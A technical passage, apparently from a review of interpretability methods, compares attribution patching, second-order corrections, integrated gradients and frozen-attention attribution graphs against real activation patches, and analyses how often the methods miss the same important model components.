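| Factual, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 75.1% |
| Factual, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – | 71.4% |

Leaving aside the doubtful Greater-Than figure for Gemma, one second-order step reduced this error for attention heads by 4% to 62%, and in one setting the error more than doubled. The 72% to 90% reduction claimed in the paper's text matches a different measure, the median error over all heads, which fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correction therefore helps most with typical heads, whose estimates were already good, and much less with the heads that a user is trying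 to find.

The error doubled on the names task in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there reach beyond the region where the Taylor expansion is accurate. With a sigmoid, for example, if s rises from −2 to 12, the true change in the attention weight is 0.88 and the gradient estimate is 1.47. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 9.3, because it applies the positive curvature at −2 over the whole distance. R is about 5 here, as high as in the case where the correction was too small, so a high R doesn't guarantee that one step will help.

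Dividing the patch into five steps brought the error in this setting down to 18.0%. Integrated gradients with ten points took the same amount of computation and had a slightly lower error. With computation matched in this way, the two methods were statistically tied in seven of nine settings. Zhang and Wang emphasize that the five steps beat integrated gradients with 35 points, which had an error of 18.5%, with less than a third of the computation.

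GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13 settings where Zhang and Wang tested it. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads included 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for plain attribution patching. But it lowered the median error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. These tests change one head at a time, while GIM is meant for changes that move several attention scores together, so its poor results on the largest effects don't show that it fails at its intended use.

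Zhang and Wang also used the MIB benchmark to compare whole circuits. Five second-order steps gave better circuits than both attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of six settings, on both of the benchmark's measures. For this test they calculated an exact, isolated correction for every connection, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections. Patching each connection directly would have taken less compute, but they don't report how circuits chosen that way score.

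For neurons, the choice of where to measure matters more than the correction. One second-order step reduced the median error by 56% to 67% before the activation function, but only by 2% to 7% after it, where the original error was already small.

### The error that more steps don't remove

Integrated gradients with ten points left an error of 40.6% on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With enough points, the method must recover the true effect, because each path changes a single head and the metric is a smooth function of that head's output. So either ten points were too few, or the path does not end at the patch that Zhang and Wang used as the reference.

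Ten points could be too few if the metric changes suddenly. If an attention weight goes from 0 to 1 within a hundredth of the path, all ten slopes can be close to zero. The second-order steps could miss the same jump, so the two methods' near-identical errors don't rule this out.

Other evidence points to a mismatch with the reference. The second-order method's step-size error should shrink roughly with the square of the number of steps, so going from one step to five should remove about 96% of it. But the total error fell only from 43.2% to 40.7%. If the total is a fixed part plus a part that shrinks at this rate, the fixed part is about 40.6%, almost the same as the error that remained with integrated gradients. This calculation is rough because average absolute errors don't have to add up like this. On the names task in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 also did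 not reduce the error.

A difference in direction could produce such a mismatch. The paper's introduction describes activation patching as inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run, but the list of symbols calls the base activation clean, and the appendix describes the path for integrated gradients as going from clean to corrupted. If the reference used one direction and the path used the other, they would measure different effects, as with the AND and OR gates, and adding more points to the path would not make them agree.

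If there is a mismatch, much of attribution patching's 51.7% error on these prompts might have nothing to do with linearization, and the same could be true of the other models' large errors on factual prompts. To check, the experimenter would set each head to the activation at the end of the path and compare the change in the metric with the reference effect, which would take one forward pass per head. If the two agreed, the problem would be too few points along the path.

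### When constant attention weights do better

A more careful treatment of the softmax can also give a worse match with real interventions. You et al. compared attribution scores with leave-one-out effects, which they measured by masking one token at a time and recording the change in the model's output. They used BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, on two sets of reviews labelled as positive or negative.

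AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, sends scores back through a linearized softmax. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, as attribution graphs do. On SST, a set of short reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26.

You et al. then held the attention weights constant in only some of the 12 layers. On SST, doing this in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, against 0.29 for the first six. They conclude that constant weights help most in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly. The best correlation, 0.30, came from holding the weights constant in the first seven to nine layers, and holding them constant in only the last three lowered the correlation to 0.21.

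Freezing an attention weight can be more accurate than linearizing it. Let T be the true effect that passes through the weight and E the linear estimate of it. Freezing gives an estimate of 0, so its error is |T|, while the error of linearizing is |E − T|. Freezing is therefore more accurate whenever E has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as T. In the sigmoid example, when s rises from 0 to 8, T is 0.5 and E is 2, so the frozen estimate is off by 0.5 and the linearized one by 1.5.

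This is limited evidence for frozen attention. CP-LRP also differs from AttnLRP in how it divides relevance between attention weights and values, so the softmax may not explain the whole gap. The experiment scored input tokens in two small BERT classifiers, one for each set of reviews, rather than components of a modern language model. Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 in the same test, but its path changes the whole input at once, so it was not estimating the effect of removing a single token.

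### Screen, flag, correct, patch

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching, flagging the unreliable estimates and correcting only those. Since even corrected estimates can be badly wrong for the most important heads, a user should finish with real patches:

1. **Screen.** Fix the prompts, the metric and the direction of the patch, then score every part with attribution patching. Score neurons after the activation function, and recompute the softmax exactly for queries and keys.
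2. **Flag.** Calculate R and mark the parts above 0.3, or above 0.1 if there is enough compute. Also mark parts with a large patch difference and a score near zero, because R can miss them.
3. **Correct.** If there are few enough marked parts to patch individually, skip this step. Otherwise, use a batched correction to decide which to patch first, and take several steps where R is above 1.
4. **Patch.** Patch the top of the new list and all the marked parts that the budget allows. Then patch random groups of the remaining parts to put a limit on the largest effect that the list could have missed.

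The third step is worthwhile only when there are many parts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. If 15% of them are marked, patching those takes 154 forward passes per prompt, fewer than correcting them one at a time would take. Scoring each head separately at every position of a 1,000-token prompt gives about a million parts, of which about 150,000 would be marked. Patching them all would be slow, so a rough correction that improves their order can save thousands of passes. For neurons scored after the activation function, the correction changes so little that a user can go straight from screening to patching.

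## What agreement between linear methods is worth

Suppose attribution patching gives a neuron a score near zero, and an attribution graph also shows it having almost no influence on the output. This agreement may be weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant, because both methods approximate the same network around the same prompt, and both can fail on saturated attention weights and on neurons that start switched off. How much the second result adds depends on how often the two methods miss the same parts of the network.

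### Two null results

Suppose 200 of a network's 1,000 parts matter, and each method misses a quarter of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 800. The first method then scores 50 important parts and 760 unimportant ones near zero. The chance that a part scored near zero matters is 50 / 810 = 6.2%, down from 20% before the test.

If the second method's errors are independent of the first's, it gives a null result for a quarter of the 50 important parts and 95% of the 760 unimportant ones. That leaves 12.5 important parts among 734.5, so a part with two null results has a 1.7% chance of being important. If both methods make the same errors, the second gives a null result for the same 810 parts, and the chance stays at 6.2%.

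The table shows cases in between, with the false alarms still independent:

| Share of the first method's misses that the second repeats | Chance that a part matters after two null results |
|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 1.7% |
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 75% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 6.5% |

The last figure is slightly higher than the 6.2% after one null result. In that row, the second method never detects an important part that the first one missed, but it wrongly flags some unimportant parts. Its null results are therefore slightly more common among the important parts.

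Two methods' misses can overlap this much even if the methods fail independently on most of the network. Suppose 40 of the 200 important parts act through saturated attention weights, where both methods always fail, and each method independently misses 10 of the other 160. Each method still misses a quarter of the important parts, but the second repeats 81% of the first one's misses, and the chance that a part is important after two null results is 5.3%.

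The same arithmetic applies to high scores. If one method gives a part a high score, there is a 79% chance that the part matters. A high score from a second method raises the chance to 98% if the two methods' errors are independent, but leaves it at 79% if their errors coincide. Shared errors do less harm here because patching the part once is enough to reveal that a high score is wrong.

### Measuring shared error

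To find out whether two methods share an error, a researcher needs the true effect Δ of patching a part and both methods' estimates, A and B, of that same patch. The signed errors are

e_A = A − Δ and e_B = B − Δ.

A and B share an error if e_A and e_B have the same sign on the same part and prompt. Across many parts, the researcher can calculate the correlation between e_A and e_B, and how often B misses an important part that A missed. The second number needs to be compared with how often B misses an important part that A found. In the example with 40 saturated parts, B misses 81% of the parts that A missed and 6% of those that A found. If the errors were independent, both figures would be 25%.

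Subtracting one method's error from the other's gives e_A − e_B = A − B, because the true effect Δ cancels. Running both methods therefore gives the exact difference between their errors without any patching, but not the error they share. If the estimates are 3 and 1, at least one is off by 1 or more, but if both are 1, their agreement puts no limit on how far they are from the true effect.

The correlation between signed errors can mislead on its own. If both methods estimate every effect at 30% of its true size, each error is −0.7Δ and the correlation is perfect, even though both methods rank every part correctly. The correlation also doesn't reflect a constant offset, because its calculation subtracts each method's average error. Lowering both methods' estimates by 0.2 on every part would leave it unchanged.

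Offsets like this are common. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compared attribution patching with real patches for every MLP neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B. At least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations, depending on the task. Researchers should therefore report each method's average signed error as well as the correlation.

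### Why correlated scores don't answer the question

Papers more often report how well two methods' scores agree with each other. In this invented example, three methods score four parts:

| Part | True effect | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores of P and Q have a correlation of 1, yet both methods miss part 2. Their correlation would also have been 1 if both had been exactly right. The scores of P and R have a correlation of −0.83, but R finds part 2, so P and R together find every part. A user who already has P's scores would therefore gain much more by adding R than by adding Q, which provides no new information.

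Scores can also agree because they share a factor. EAP-IG and RelP, for example, each multiply δ by a different coefficient. For a part whose activation is a single number, the logarithm of the score's size is log|δ| plus the logarithm of the coefficient's size. Suppose the variance of log|δ| across parts is three times that of each coefficient's logarithm, and the two methods' coefficients are unrelated to each other and to δ. The logarithms of the scores then have a correlation of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, entirely because both scores include δ.

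### The closest published comparison

A useful study would score the same parts with a gradient method and with a frozen-attention graph, then check both sets of scores by patching those parts in the original model. A brief search found no such study.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, come closest. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They scored MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features, each with integrated gradients and with a version of RelP that freezes attention weights and normalization denominators, as an attribution graph does.

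For each method, they kept the highest-scoring neurons in the original model, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the difference between the two verbs' logits remained. They also tested removing the chosen neurons instead. The frozen method did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting. Its circuits of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

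This limits how much the frozen method can have missed on this task, because the averages that replaced the other neurons carry no information about a particular subject. The task may also suit frozen attention unusually well. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, so the heads may attend to the same positions in both.

The experiment doesn't measure whether the methods miss the same neurons, because each score describes a whole circuit. Two circuits that each preserve 90% of the behaviour could lack the same neuron or different ones. Testing the combined circuit would help tell these cases apart. If the top 100 neurons from each method together preserve more of the behaviour than an equally large circuit from either method alone, the two methods are probably finding different important neurons.

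Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the MIB benchmark, which scores circuits by how far their performance is from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. RelP and attribution patching both averaged 0.08, where 0 is perfect, but their scores on individual tasks differed. Attribution patching did better on the easier of two sets of science questions (0.11 against RelP's 0.15) and worse on the harder set (0.18 against 0.15).

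### What tables of average error leave out

Several papers compare more than one linear method with real patches of the same parts, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did for attribution patching and RelP (without freezing attention). Correlations like theirs say very little about whether the methods fail on the same parts. If r_A and r_B are the correlations of two methods with the true effects, the correlation between the methods' own scores can be anywhere in the range

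r_A r_B ± √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²)).

For the residual stream of Qwen2-7B, the published correlations are 0.23 and 0.55, so the correlation between the two sets of scores could be anywhere from −0.69 to 0.94. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did very well, the range is 0.89 to 0.997. Even there, the errors that remain after fitting a straight line to each method could be identical or exactly opposite.

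Similar averages can also reflect errors that the experiment itself made the methods share. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* gives total errors for several methods on the same neurons of Gemma-2-9B, as a percentage of the total size of the true effects:

| Method | Names | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 1.828% |
| One second-order step | 1.321% | 1.758% |
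| Five second-order steps | 1.313% | 1.757% |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.313% | 1.757% |

Each correction in the last two rows covered only 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer and kept the attribution patching estimate for the other 98%, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of the remaining error is probably the original error on those uncorrected neurons, which every row shares.

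### Agreement across prompts

A null result that a single method repeats across many prompts has the same weakness, because attribution patching tends to make the same errors on different prompts. In a small test on GPT-2 in the same paper, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and each component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another.

The errors recur so reliably that they can sometimes be measured on one set of prompts and corrected on another. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, researchers made 1,600 real patches on 50 factual prompts, calculated each patched head's average error, and used it to correct that head's estimated average effect on 100 new prompts. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any patches on the new prompts. Independent errors would mostly have averaged out, leaving little to correct.

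The same procedure increased the error by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where attribution patching gave those heads high scores. A head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on others.

### An experiment that would measure joint misses

The comparison needs no new technique:

1. **Match the parts.** Start with attention heads and MLP neurons, which exist in the original model and need no transcoder. Score neurons after the activation function.
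2. **Estimate the same patch twice.** Use one metric, such as a logit difference, one base run and one δ per part. Multiply δ by the ordinary gradient, then by the gradient from a second backward pass that holds attention patterns and normalization denominators constant. The estimates then differ only because of freezing.
3. **Measure the true effect.** Patch each part in the original model and let everything downstream recompute, including attention and normalization. Repeat the patch with the attention patterns frozen, to see how much of the effect passes through them.
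4. **Group the parts.** Separate parts by how much the patch changed later attention weights, and by how much of the change in MLP outputs came from neurons whose pre-activation changed sign.
5. **Count the misses.** Decide in advance what counts as an important part and as a miss. In each group, report how many important parts both methods missed, only one missed, and neither missed.

The attention groups should also separate weights that start near zero or one from those in between. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a small weight α becomes large only once its score changes by about log(1/α), which is 6.2 for a weight of 0.002. A patch that changes the score this much should produce joint misses. If the weight starts near 0.5, only the frozen method should miss the change.

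A second stage could test actual attribution graphs, using single-layer transcoders because their features are easier to remove. Both methods should estimate the effect of setting a feature to zero. The graph's estimate should be the signed sum over all paths to the logits, not the influence score. If this stage finds additional effects that both methods miss, those misses would involve the transcoders, since the first stage measured the effect of freezing.

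The compute required is modest. Patching all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts would take about 17 minutes at the speed *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports for an H100. Including the frozen runs would roughly double that. Patching every neuron in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt on a smaller GPU, so patching three layers on 100 prompts would take between 4 and 11 hours.

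If patching everything is too slow, the researcher should patch a random sample that includes parts from every score range. Patching only the top of one method's list can't reveal the parts that the linear methods miss together, because those parts are further down. The errors in the top parts also aren't typical of the rest. In the paper, correcting the remaining neurons by the median error of the top ones made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

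The number of misses limits how precisely the conditional miss rate can be estimated. If A misses 10 important parts and B also misses 8 of them, the 95% interval for B's conditional miss rate runs from 49% to 94%. With 40 out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%. Both intervals assume the misses are independent, so they are too narrow when the same heads fail on prompt after prompt. The researcher should therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts, and should use several tasks. Results for one model may not carry over to another, as Wulff and Cangelosi found with their two robot models.

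A user with one model and a practical question can run a much smaller test by patching 300 parts chosen at random from those that both methods score near zero. At the rates in the first example, about 5 of the 300 would matter if the misses were independent, and about 19 if the errors coincided fully. The fraction that matter directly estimates the chance that two null results are wrong, whatever the reason for the misses.

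### Which disagreements to follow up

Parts on which the methods disagree are good candidates for patching when the methods' errors are independent. In the first example, which has independent errors, about half of the parts with one high score and one null result matter, compared with a fifth of all parts. When the methods share most of their misses, as in the example with saturated attention, the proportion falls to about a fifth, because most of the important parts they miss get null results from both methods.

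Many disagreements come only from the differences in definition described earlier, such as direct against total effects. Once the definitions match, the pattern of the two scores suggests what to test:

| Ordinary gradient | Frozen attention | Likely reason | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | The part changes where heads attend | Patch it with attention free, then frozen |
| Near zero | Large | Effects through values and attention weights cancel in the gradient | Patch it with attention free |
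| Positive | Negative | The effect through attention weights is larger and has the opposite sign | Patch it with attention free, then frozen |

The first row is the most useful for someone reading an attribution graph. Suppose a part scores 1.2 with the ordinary gradient and 0.1 when only attention is frozen. The difference, 1.1, is the gradient's estimate of the part's effect through changes in attention patterns. If a real patch has an effect of 1.0 when the patterns are free to change and 0.1 when they are frozen, the graph has left out most of what the part does. If the effect is 0.1 both times, the gradient overestimated the effect of the attention changes, and the graph correctly shows a small effect.

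Kamath and colleagues give an example of such a gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but nothing in it explained why the model reversed the meaning. The researchers decomposed the attention scores of the heads behind these edges and found that features for "opposite" at the attending position contributed to the scores. Suppressing those features in the queries made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict words close to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". A large gradient score for the "opposite" features through the queries would have pointed to the missing step, if the heads weren't saturated.

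For graphs built from neurons, a user can find this kind of disagreement but has fewer ways to explain it. Arora and colleagues note in the ADAG paper that they have not yet studied how pairs of neurons contribute to attention scores. A user can still patch a neuron twice, once with attention free to change and once with it frozen. Comparing the two results shows whether the neuron's effect depends on attention, but not which other neurons are involved.
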